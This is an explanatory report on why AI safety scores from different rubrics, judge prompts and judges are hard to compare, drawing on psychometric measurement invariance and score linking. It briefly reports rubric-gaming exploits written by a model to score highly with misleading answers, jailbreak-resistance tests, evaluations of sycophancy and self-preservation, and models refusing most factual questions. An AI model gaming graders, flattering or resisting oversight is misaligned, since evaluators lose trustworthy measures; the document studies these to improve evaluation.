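Researchers can find which version of a judge's instructions works best by comparing the judge's grades with human grades. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report for the US research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of presenting a rubric. One of their test sets has 596 responses to HarmBench requests. Three people marked each response as 0 or 1, and the sum of their marks gave a grade from 0 to 3. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's grade and the human grade, as a fraction of the scale.

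With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the original rubric in a single prompt gave an error of 0.098, or about 0.3 points on the 0-to-3 scale. Splitting the rubric into weighted subcriteria raised the error to 0.235, and asking a language model to rewrite the rubric in more detail raised it to 0.436. Software designed to reduce the error by automatically tuning the prompt on synthetic examples gave the worst result, 0.469, which is an average error of 1.4 points.

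The choice of judge mattered much less than the choice of prompt. With the simple prompt, all five judges had errors between 0.098 and 0.146. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five had an error of 0.436 or 0.437, which suggests that the fault was more in the rubric than in the judges. The automatic tuning failed badly only with GPT-4.1, while the other four judges had errors of 0.116 to 0.153. An organization that borrows another's prompt therefore can't safely assume that it will work equally well with a different judge.

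Tan and colleagues got slightly better agreement when each criterion had its own judge, perhaps because they separated criteria that were already distinct, such as empathy and verbosity. Dev and colleagues instead split one judgment about harm into parts that a model had invented. Their study also left out reasoning models, which might cope better with complicated instructions.

Evidence from outside safety also favors simple rubrics with good examples. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) studied essay scoring and instruction following in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. Representative examples and extra context increased agreement between human raters and automated judges, while more complex rubrics and conservative rules for combining scores tended to reduce it.

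Some edits change scores without affecting agreement between judges. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service answer that invents a 60-day return window when the real policy allows 30 days. If the rubric asks only for a helpful, factual and clear answer, a judge may score it highly because it reads well. To measure how often this happens, the Amazon team had one model write responses meant to satisfy a criterion's wording while defeating its purpose. A fixed judge scored the responses from 0 to 10, and a third model checked whether those scoring 7 or more really were exploits.

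Under the original criteria, 46.4% of attempts to get a high score with a misleading answer succeeded. The team then edited the criteria, for example by capping the score in certain cases or listing things the judge shouldn't reward, and the success rate fell to 36.0%. Agreement between judges barely changed, with alpha going from 0.531 to 0.519. Two organizations with different criteria could therefore use the same judge and see similar agreement, but differ by about 10 percentage points in how often a misleading answer gets a high score.

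The exact rates are uncertain because human reviewers confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the checking model flagged. Roy and colleagues also used general data on human preferences, and they exclude hard safety limits from the method's scope. The result still matters for safety rubrics, because agreement between judges is weak evidence of how well a rubric will hold up once developers train models to score well on it.

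### Different weights

Weights are easier to study than wording, because researchers can recalculate the same results as often as they like. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models and grouped the results into nine scores per model. They combined the nine scores in six ways, each meant to reflect a different user's priorities. A healthcare provider, for instance, might care most about made-up facts and privacy, while a company choosing a coding assistant might put more weight on secure code.

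Among the 15 models with the best average scores, four different ones came first under at least one set of weights. These are the ranks of five of the 15:

| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
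| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 15 |

GPT-4o moved the most because its scores were so uneven. It scored 91.1 out of 100 for privacy, the highest of any model, but only 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Qwen3.5-27B showed the reverse pattern, with 48.4 for privacy and 99.5 for jailbreaks. The mean Kendall's tau between the six rankings was 0.455, and switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average.

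To check whether the weights they had chosen were unusual, Deniz and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. Across all the models, the resulting rankings had a mean tau of 0.775 with the equal-weight ranking. One of the top four models under equal weights came first in 82% of the draws, although eight models came first at least once. On average, only 67% of the equal-weight top five stayed in the top five. So the broad tiers were fairly stable, but the order within the top tier depended on the weights. Some of the difference between 0.775 and 0.455 is unsurprising, because the full list includes weak models that almost any weights would put near the bottom.

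The same project gives the most reassuring result about judge models. When the team regraded the full set of tests with a different general-purpose judge, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. This is compatible with the near-chance agreement that Vishnubhotla's team found on financial advice, because each aiXamine score averages hundreds or thousands of prompts, so many disagreements about single answers cancel out. The scores also cover a very wide range, which makes a high correlation more likely. And a correlation doesn't show whether one judge is harsher by the same amount everywhere, since that lowers every score without changing the order.

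This is a fairly good outcome for organizations with different priorities. A hospital and a software company should rank models differently, and the nine separate scores let them do so.

### When organizations test the same models

In the examples so far, a single team made all the changes. Direct comparisons between organizations are rarer. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) says it wasn't aiming for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, because each company knows its own models better and has different access to them than to the other's.

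Several results from OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's Claude models depended on details of the method. In one jailbreak test, the raw scores made OpenAI's o3 look safer than Claude, but the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's errors. In another test, OpenAI gave Claude conversations that human testers had used to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. Claude did well, but the testers had never looked for Claude's weak points. OpenAI also dropped one kind of instruction from some tests because the two companies' models handle it differently.

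On the test for made-up facts, the scoring rule could change which company's models come out ahead. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements. A rubric that penalizes only false statements would favor Claude, and one that also penalizes refusals could favor OpenAI. Neither rule is obviously wrong, since a medical service may prefer a chatbot that admits it doesn't know, but not one that refuses to answer most patients.

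Anthropic and OpenAI tested different things when they evaluated each other's models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists Anthropic's test areas as sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse. OpenAI found some of these scenarios valuable because its own tests didn't cover them, so the exercise was good at finding gaps in testing. But because each company used its own tests, the results don't show how much their scores would have differed if they had graded the same transcripts.

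Government institutes have come closer to a controlled comparison. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore run the same public tests on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the first results differed by more than 5 percentage points, even though the American and Singaporean teams had given the model the same worked examples. The teams shared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the final answer from the model's output and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

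The teams also tested reading comprehension and included some questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. They deliberately used different prompts. The scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States, whose team had spent more time on its prompts and told the model to reason step by step.

These tests have answer keys, so neither a rubric nor a judge can explain the gaps. Organizations that use identical safety rubrics could still get different scores because they ran the model differently. But the math results show that a gap can shrink quickly once people share their code and outputs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also discussed having teams register their methods before testing, which would catch some of these differences sooner.

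*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the network now called the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a later exercise in which members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. According to UK AISI, the British member, the best pass rates for any combination of model and risk were about 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversations. Agents may well be less safe than chatbots, but the two exercises also used different models, topics and amounts of data. These differences make the results hard to compare even though the members design their tests together, so the institutes treat the drop as a sign of the likely direction of the difference, not a measurement of its size.

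### What a buyer could still conclude

DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate of the six models under every one of Zhang's prompts, by at least 5 points. A gap that large persists when the prompt changes, as long as the models being compared get the same one.

But buyers often have to compare scores from different rubrics, which can reverse even the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5. If DeepSeek's vendor used the most lenient prompt for its model, it would report a harmful rate of 13.3%. If GLM-5's vendor used the harshest for its own, it would report 26.6%. A buyer would conclude that DeepSeek V3 was about half as harmful as GLM-5, although each of the 12 prompts rates DeepSeek V3 as more harmful when applied to both models. Of the 144 ways to pair one of DeepSeek's 12 rates with one of GLM-5's, 25 make GLM-5 look worse. A reversal may be more likely than that when vendors choose their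 own prompts.

Only the largest differences between models hold when the models get different prompts. GPT-4.1 never went above 5.2% and MiniMax M2 never went above 4.2%, so both look safer than DeepSeek V3 with any combination of prompts. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only about 2 points apart on average, so a buyer can't rank them with confidence even if both get the same prompt.

The harmful rates themselves are not comparable across prompts. A hospital that rejected any model with a harmful rate above 20% would accept DeepSeek V3 with three of the prompts and reject it with the other nine. Zhang's prompts all used the same definition of harm, judge model and 400 requests, whereas two organizations with custom rubrics may differ on all three.

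## When do two sets of scores measure the same thing?

A hospital that would accept DeepSeek V3 under one judge prompt and reject it under another has a problem familiar to survey researchers. Suppose Germans and Americans rate how strongly they disagree that immigrants should be welcome, and the Germans average half a point higher. The Germans may be more hostile to immigration, or the German translation may sound stronger, so that people with the same views disagree with it more. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the averages alone.

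Measurement invariance holds when people with equal amounts of the construct being measured get equal expected scores, whichever group they belong to. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariant scores can still differ between groups. The difference then lies in the construct, not in the questionnaire. For safety scores, the construct might be how harmful a chatbot's medical advice is, and the groups might be two companies that each grade with their own rubric.

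### Intercepts and loadings

The standard model treats the score on each criterion as a straight-line function of the construct, plus noise. For criterion $i$ in group $g$,

$$x_{ig} = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\eta + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

Here $x$ is the observed score and $\eta$ is the construct level, the true amount of whatever the criterion is supposed to measure, which nobody observes directly. The intercept $\tau$ (unrelated to Kendall's tau) is the expected score when the construct level is zero. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the expected score rises when the construct level rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages to zero.

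Suppose higher scores mean more harm. A rubric that penalizes every answer without a disclaimer will give some harm points to a chatbot whose advice is safe, which raises the intercept. A rubric that leaves out drug interactions will miss part of the harm, so its scores will rise more slowly than the harm does, which lowers the loading.

Now take two companies. A's chatbot has a true harm level of 0.30 and B's has 0.50. A grades its own chatbot with a rubric that has $\tau = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 1$, and B uses one with $\tau = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.6$. Their expected scores are

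$$\text{A: } 0.10 + 1 \times 0.30 = 0.40 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0 + 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.30$$

B's chatbot looks safer even though it does more harm. This can happen without either company cheating, and testing more transcripts wouldn't help because noise isn't the cause. B would report the higher number only if its true harm level exceeded 0.67, more than twice A's.

The ranking comes out right if either rubric grades both chatbots:

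| | A's chatbot (true harm 0.30) | B's chatbot (true harm 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| A's rubric | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B's rubric | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Anyone who knew the intercepts and loadings could convert one company's score to the other's scale. In practice the companies don't know them either.

### What each level of invariance permits

Psychometricians distinguish several levels of invariance, and each supports more comparisons than the one below it. This is how Leitgöb and colleagues define them, with criteria in place of survey questions:

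| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria measure the construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the construct is related to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also average construct levels |
| Strict | Also the amount of random error | The same as scalar |

Metric invariance is enough to compare changes in scores. If A's and B's rubrics had the same loading but different intercepts, researchers could compare how much a new safeguard reduces harm at each company, because a constant offset disappears when they subtract the "after" score from the "before" score. They still couldn't tell whose chatbot is more harmful, so a buyer who wants to rank products needs scalar invariance. The two rubrics in the example don't even have metric invariance.

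Custom rubrics can fail to measure the same thing before anyone estimates a factor loading. If one rubric covers emergency advice and privacy while another covers emergency advice and drug interactions, they share only one criterion, and it hardly makes sense to ask about configural invariance for the others.

### How researchers test for it

The usual test is to fit a series of nested factor models, each a restricted version of the one before. A factor model estimates loadings from how scores on different criteria rise and fall together. For a rubric, the data would be a table with one row per transcript and one column per criterion. Researchers first fit the model in both groups and let the loadings and intercepts differ. If it fits acceptably and each criterion is reasonably related to the construct, configural invariance holds. They then force the loadings to be equal and check how much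 worse the model fits. Finally, they force the intercepts to be equal as well and check the fit again.

A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much better a model fits than one in which the criteria are unrelated. A drop of more than about 0.01 usually counts as evidence against invariance. Researchers used to rely on a chi-square test of the difference in fit, but Leitgöb and colleagues say it is often too restrictive and sensitive to sample size. With 50,000 transcripts, an evaluator could reject invariance because of a difference too small to matter.

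Other indices have their own cut-offs. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a questionnaire about young children's teeth, allows a change of 0.015 in RMSEA, a measure of misfit. For SRMR, also a measure of misfit, it allows 0.030 at the metric step and 0.010 at the scalar step. It notes that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or cut-offs. An organization that reports "our rubric passed an invariance test" should therefore say which test it used, preferably one chosen in advance.

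Researchers can also check one criterion at a time. A criterion shows differential item functioning if groups at the same level of the construct have different expected scores on it. The difference is uniform if it is the same at every level, which means the intercepts differ, and nonuniform if it grows or shrinks with the level, which means the loadings differ. If Gemini 2.5 Flash regularly faulted Hindi responses for missing warnings but excused the same omission in English responses, as it did once in the Canadian study, the criterion would show differential item functioning by language.

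Researchers can find such gaps by adding group membership to the factor model as a direct influence on the criterion. If membership still predicts the score after the model accounts for the construct level, the criterion has a uniform gap. This method needs less data than the full series of models. But the standard version assumes equal loadings, so it misses nonuniform gaps unless researchers add a term that lets the construct's effect vary by group.

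### When only some criteria match

Full invariance is rare in survey data. A common fallback is partial invariance, in which at least two questions have equal loadings and intercepts and the rest may differ. The comparison of averages then depends on the matching questions. Studies disagree about whether two are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient, and later simulations in which it worked as well as newer methods under various conditions.

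Suppose two pharmacy chains grade emergency advice and questions about current medicines the same way but define dangerous drug combinations differently. Partial invariance would let them compare their chatbots, as long as all three criteria reflect one construct. That is a big assumption for safety, because a chatbot that reliably sends people with chest pain to hospital may still fail to warn them about dangerous combinations with warfarin. Its scores on the two matching criteria would then be weak evidence of how well it handles drug combinations.

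With many groups, researchers sometimes let every loading and intercept differ a little, assuming that the differences are spread around zero with a small variance, such as 0.01. This works well if the differences are small and cancel out. If they are large or systematic, the method pulls the odd group towards the average and distorts the others. Developers who grade their own models all have a reason to be lenient, so there is little reason to expect their differences to cancel out.

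*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that psychology studies rarely test for measurement invariance and that violations are frequent. In nearly half of the comparisons that failed even the configural test, the groups differed in the number of underlying factors. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) suggests that researchers neglect these tests partly because a failed test doesn't show why the measurements differ, so they can learn little from it.

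The tests detect only criteria that behave differently from the others, a limitation that matters a lot for AI judges. If B's judge is lenient on every criterion, lowering each score in proportion to the criterion's loading, the data look exactly as they would if B's chatbot did less harm. No factor model can distinguish these two cases from the scores alone.

Survey researchers usually can't avoid this problem, since they can't ask a German to answer as an American. Evaluators can avoid it by having two organizations grade the same transcript. The construct level is then equal by design, so any systematic gap between their scores must come from the rubrics or the judges. They can also find out why the scores differ by changing one part of the judge configuration at a time and regrading the transcript. So invariance should be easier to check between two AI companies than between two countries,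 if the companies are willing to share transcripts.

### Yes-or-no criteria are harder to compare

Many safety scores are the percentage of responses that a judge calls harmful, and for such scores scalar invariance isn't enough. In *Does strict invariance matter?*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) found that scalar invariance lets researchers compare average construct levels when questions have a few ordered answers and the model is specified correctly, but not when questions have only two answers. To compare the plain averages of the scores, researchers need strict invariance in both cases, which means the groups must also have the same amount of random error.

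Error doesn't cancel out when a verdict depends on a cut-off. Suppose a judge calls a response harmful when its severity plus some normally distributed noise passes a fixed cut-off. If a response is one unit below the cut-off, the judge will call it harmful about 16% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about 31% of the time when the standard deviation is 2. The noisier judge reports almost twice the harmful rate, even though the cut-off and the definition of harm are the same. For a response above the cut-off, extra noise would lower the rate instead.

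An organization that switches to a cheaper, noisier judge could make a fairly safe chatbot look more dangerous without changing its rubric.

### Invariance across organizations and across models

So far the groups have been organizations with different rubrics. The models under test can also be groups, and it is important to keep the two cases apart. If organization $o$ grades model $m$, the expected score is

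$$E[x_{om}] = \tau_{om} + \lambda_{om}\,\eta_m$$

Scores are invariant across organizations if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ don't depend on $o$, and invariant across models if they don't depend on $m$. In the example of A and B, each rubric treats both chatbots alike, so scores are invariant across models but not across organizations. If two organizations share a rubric and a judge configuration, their scores will be invariant across organizations but may not be invariant across models, because the judge may be harsher on one model's style of writing than on another's.

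Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how this distorts attack success rates, which measure how often testers manage to get a system to do something harmful. Suppose a judge recognizes real successes at a true positive rate TPR and wrongly flags failures at a false positive rate FPR. If the true success rate is $\eta$, the expected measured rate is

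$$E[\text{measured rate}] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\eta$$

This is the straight-line model again, with the false positive rate as the intercept and the difference between the two rates as the loading.

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes on the first system and 90% on the second, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of failures as successes. The loadings are both 0.6, so the whole gap comes from the intercepts. Checking only the judge's accuracy on each system would not reveal this problem.

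In practice, a judge's error rate can differ between the systems it grades. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that a rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful behavior, a mistake that was rare with other models. They also cite evidence that judges favor their own outputs, and that measured success rates fall as responses get longer, plausibly because the judge makes different errors on longer text. They recommend that evaluators report a judge's error rates separately for each system, which studies rarely do.

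Besides a valid judge, Chouldechova and colleagues require that two success rates estimate quantities worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence. They found a published comparison that fails this condition because one method got 392 tries at each request and the other got one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is about 98%. With a custom rubric, it would be the same mistake to compare one company's average transcript score with another's worst score from ten transcripts.

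The test prompts also have to match the claim. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten prompts on political activities, only one would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Even with a perfect judge, a high compliance rate on that set wouldn't show that a model is unsafe.

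Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about tests of capability. They start from the psychometrician William Meredith's definition of invariance, which covers the whole distribution of scores and not only the average:

$$F(x \mid \eta, g) = F(x \mid \eta)$$

Once the construct level is known, the group $g$ should make no further difference to the scores. They doubt that benchmarks meet this condition across models. MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer can raise its model's average score by training it on law. They write that it would be absurd to say this increases the model's general intelligence.

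Training a model towards a public safety rubric can have the same effect. The judge and the rubric are the same for every model, but the trained model scores higher than other models that are equally safe.

Sühr and colleagues do not object to using benchmarks to rank models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests, the models' accuracy changed a lot but their order stayed much the same. However, Sühr and colleagues say that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and commercial chatbots are generally trained on different data.

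They also ask what a sample of models would consist of. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are derived from a few original models. A factor analysis that treats them as independent subjects would have much less information than its sample size suggests. Evaluators can partly avoid this by analyzing transcripts instead, although transcripts from the same model are also related.

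### Does a comparison need invariance at all?

Some social scientists think their field takes invariance too seriously. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, complained that scholars discard useful measures because the questions aren't related to each other in the same way everywhere, even when the measures correlate strongly with what they ought to predict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, offered an explanation for many failed tests. If a country's average is close to the top or bottom of a survey scale, its answers have little room to vary, so the questions can't be related to each other as they are in a country near the middle. This would happen even if everyone understood the questions identically.

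The argument also applies to safety scores, many of which are close to one end of their scale. A yes-or-no criterion has a variance of 0.25 when the harmful rate is 50%, but only about 0.02 when the rate is 2%. If a cautious model almost never breaks a rule, its scores give a factor model hardly any variation from which to estimate the loadings. A failed test may then mean only that one model is much safer than the other. Even A's rubric has this problem, because its line would exceed 1 once true harm exceeded 0.90, so a score capped at 1 would have to level off.

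In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. They reject the claim about correlations between questions. They also object to Welzel's treatment of values as formative, meaning that the answers make up the construct, as rent and food prices make up the cost of living. Factor models assume a reflective measure, in which the construct causes the answers, as depression causes both poor sleep and low appetite. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel's group gave too little theoretical support for the formative view and ignored the problems it creates for validating a measure. In its rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, the group stands by its original claim and presents a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

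Many safety rubrics look formative, whatever the right view of human values. The pharmacy's score adds up emergency advice, questions about the patient and dangerous drug combinations, and no single hidden trait has to cause all three. A poor result on a factor-based test is then weaker evidence against the rubric. But this doesn't make custom rubrics comparable. If a score is only the sum of its parts, two rubrics with different parts measure different things by definition, with no common construct behind them.

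Correlations with other variables don't make the scores comparable either. In the example of A and B, both scores rise linearly with true harm, so across many chatbots each rubric's expected scores would correlate perfectly with harm. Each company could show that its rubric predicts real incidents, yet a buyer who compared 0.40 with 0.30 would still pick the wrong chatbot. Welzel and colleagues may be right that non-invariance does little damage to correlations, but a buyer needs to compare levels.

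A more radical objection is that invariance isn't necessary even for comparing averages. A drug can have a meaningful average effect even if it helps some patients more than others, and an average over a fixed set of questions is likewise meaningful even if some questions work differently in different groups. Removing those questions changes what the questionnaire measures, and may remove a real difference along with the supposed bias. Partial invariance also has the odd result that Poland may be compared with Germany on different questions than with Austria. Every statistical correction depends on assumptions about which questions are biased, and a short questionnaire rarely provides enough data to test them. On this view, it would be better to report non-invariance as extra uncertainty around the result.

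This is a good defense of running one rubric on every model, as HELM Safety did with its benchmarks. If a model does much worse on drug interactions than its other results would predict, buyers should know, and an evaluator shouldn't drop the criterion to make a factor model fit. But the defense depends on a fixed set of questions. Even people who hold this view want the questions to be equivalent in some non-statistical sense, such as being accurate translations of each other. Two companies that define "dangerous advice" differently don't meet that condition, so none of these objections supports comparing their raw scores.

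### Judges with the right order and the wrong scale

Evaluators often choose a judge because it ranks responses in the same order as people do. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) shows that this does not guarantee agreement on which responses are good enough. In the paper's data, workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale of 1 to 9, where 7 or more means good enough to use without edits. Suppose a worker gives five responses 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them in the same order as the worker, but three of the worker's scores are 7 or more and none of the judge's are.

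Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of 4,501 responses. To measure ordering, they took pairs of responses that a worker had rated differently and checked how often the judge preferred the same one, counting ties as half. Twenty-five configurations scored at least 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The workers found 61.1% of responses acceptable, while the judges' rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly every response the same score.

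A judge's skill at ordering responses was almost no guide to how high it scored them. Opus and a fine-tuned judge performed almost identically on pairs, at 0.595 and 0.596, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. For a safety evaluator with a pass mark, the error that matters is in the share of responses accepted, and matching the average score doesn't prevent it. One version of GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.12 points above the workers, but its scores clustered near the cut-off, and it accepted 78.4% of responses.

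A judge can get better at ordering single responses while its averages get worse. Lyu and Thompson changed the prompt of one fine-tuned judge so that the judge saw examples and graded several responses together. Its accuracy on pairs rose from 0.596 to 0.658, but the correlation between its average score for each occupation and the workers' average fell from 0.254 to 0.087. They found the same pattern on a separate set of tasks and workers, using criteria they had fixed in advance, though only for this one family of judges.

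These ratings measure work quality, not safety, and only one worker rated each response, so some of the disagreement may be the workers' own inconsistency. But random inconsistency can't explain why 29 of the 33 configurations were harsher than the workers on average. An organization that reports a harmful rate should choose its judge by how well it reproduces a harmful rate. When Lyu and Thompson picked the judge with the best ordering on half of the tasks, its acceptance rate on the other half was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Picking the judge with the most accurate acceptance rate instead cut the error to 5.8 points and lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.018.

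### Separating the judge from the response

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from exam design. Item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. In their version, the responses take the place of the students, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. The probability that a judge with prompt $p$ gives response $j$ a score of at least $k$ is

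$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the quality of the response. The threshold $b_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to score above or below that mark, so a strict prompt has high thresholds. The discrimination $a_p$ is how sharply the probability rises around the threshold. Thresholds do the job of intercepts here, and discrimination does the job of loadings. With $a_p = 1$, for example, a response of quality 0.5 has a 50% chance of reaching a score whose threshold is 0.5. If another prompt puts that threshold at 1.5, the chance is 27%.

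The responses are the same each time, so quality has no prompt in its subscript, and a change in scores can be attributed to the prompt. Choi and colleagues make small changes to a prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and set two conditions for a consistent judge. First, the similarity in estimated quality among responses with the same score should vary by less than 10% across versions of the prompt. Second, at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality should come from real differences between responses, with the rest due to uncertainty in the estimates.

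Only judges that pass are then compared with people. This comparison can reveal a judge that separates good responses from bad ones as widely as people do but is consistently stricter or more lenient. Ordinary tests of invariance can miss this difference.

Choi and colleagues treat a full rewording of the prompt as a new instrument that needs its own check. By that standard, even Zhang's 12 prompts are separate instruments. If the first stage uses only one judge's scores, the "quality" it estimates is whatever that judge responds to consistently, so a judge that reliably rewarded a polite tone could pass.

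### Judges that don't notice a change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for this kind of failure. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, which they call invariance (in a narrower sense than the psychometric one), and change its verdict when an edit changes the construct, which they call sensitivity. A judge that gives every response the same verdict has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, so they insist on reporting both.

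The construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style, while others made it overreach, for example by turning a method that "may improve performance in this basin" into one that improves performance in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict, so no model was checking itself. Across seven judges and four domains, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. In the straight-line model, these judges have a low loading.

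All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made more certain, with an average difference in sensitivity of about 12 percentage points. Chen and colleagues didn't test safety rubrics, but the same weakness would be serious in medicine. "Ibuprofen may be fine for some people" and "ibuprofen is safe for you" differ mainly in certainty, and someone on warfarin who believed the second could die.

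Good agreement with human labels doesn't show that a judge responds to the construct. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features of the text, and these reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge can therefore get part of its agreement from surface features alone. If two organizations used the same judge and it didn't respond to the construct, their scores would agree with each other but miss the same harms.

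An organization can run a small version of this test on its own rubric. The pharmacy's evaluators could take a transcript in which the chatbot correctly tells a user to call an ambulance, delete that sentence, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. They could also reword the sentence in the original transcript and check that the verdict stays the same.

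## Can scores from different rubrics be converted to one scale?

If company B could share its transcripts, company A could grade them with its own rubric and wouldn't need to convert B's scores. Often B can't share them because they contain patients' messages or secret test questions, and sometimes only the score of an old evaluation survives. The two companies can still grade the same set of anchor transcripts, each with its own rubric, and use the results to find a formula that converts B's scores to A's scale.

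Educational testers call converting scores to a common scale "linking". The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a report to the US Congress on whether school tests could share a scale, compares linking to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The temperature formula is exact, but testers have to estimate theirs from data, and two reading tests, unlike two thermometers, may not measure the same thing.

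### Equating and weaker links

Equating, the strictest kind of linking, is for different forms of one test, such as the versions of the SAT given on different dates. The forms must follow the same blueprint, have about the same difficulty and reliability, and serve the same purpose under the same testing conditions. A student should then have no reason to prefer one form to another. If one form is less reliable, a weak student who is willing to gamble should choose it, because luck affects the result more. A developer that expects its chatbot to fail has the same reason to choose a noisy judge and a small set of transcripts.

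The National Research Council describes three weaker kinds of link:

| Kind of link | What the tests need | What the linked scores support |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | The same blueprint, difficulty, reliability, conditions and purpose | Using either score in place of the other |
| Calibration | The same framework, but length and reliability may differ | Reporting both on one scale, with different margins of error |
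| Projection | A group that took both tests, which may measure different things | Predicting one score from the other, in one direction |
| Moderation | Neither a common design nor comparable groups | Very general comparisons |

Custom rubrics almost never meet the conditions for equating, since each organization writes its own blueprint. Two rubrics that define a harm in the same way might allow calibration. If they cover different harms, anchor transcripts can at best support projection, which predicts a score on one rubric from a score on the other. A formula that predicts rubric A's scores from rubric B's can't simply be reversed to predict B's from A's. Projected scores also vary less than real ones, so the worst chatbots would look better than they are.

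### Converting B's score to A's scale

In the earlier example, A's rubric gave A's chatbot 0.40 and B's rubric gave B's chatbot 0.30, although B's chatbot did more harm. Suppose both companies now grade the same anchor transcripts. A's scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and B's have a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Linear equating matches the two means and the two standard deviations, so a score $x$ from B becomes

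$$0.45 + \frac{0.20}{0.12}(x - 0.21)$$

B's chatbot scored 0.30, which is three quarters of a standard deviation above B's anchor mean. Three quarters of a standard deviation above A's anchor mean is 0.60, the score B's chatbot would have received on A's rubric. Comparing that 0.60 with the 0.40 for A's chatbot restores the true order. Neither company had to know its own intercept or loading to make this conversion.

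The formula uses the same arithmetic as equating, but that doesn't make the two rubrics interchangeable. The formula assumes that the spread in scores comes from the transcripts and not from the judge. If random error in B's judge raised the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.15, the formula would convert a score of 0.30 to 0.57. If the relationship between the rubrics' scores is curved, for example because B caps its scores, the companies could match percentiles instead, so that a score at B's 80th percentile becomes the score at A's 80th percentile.

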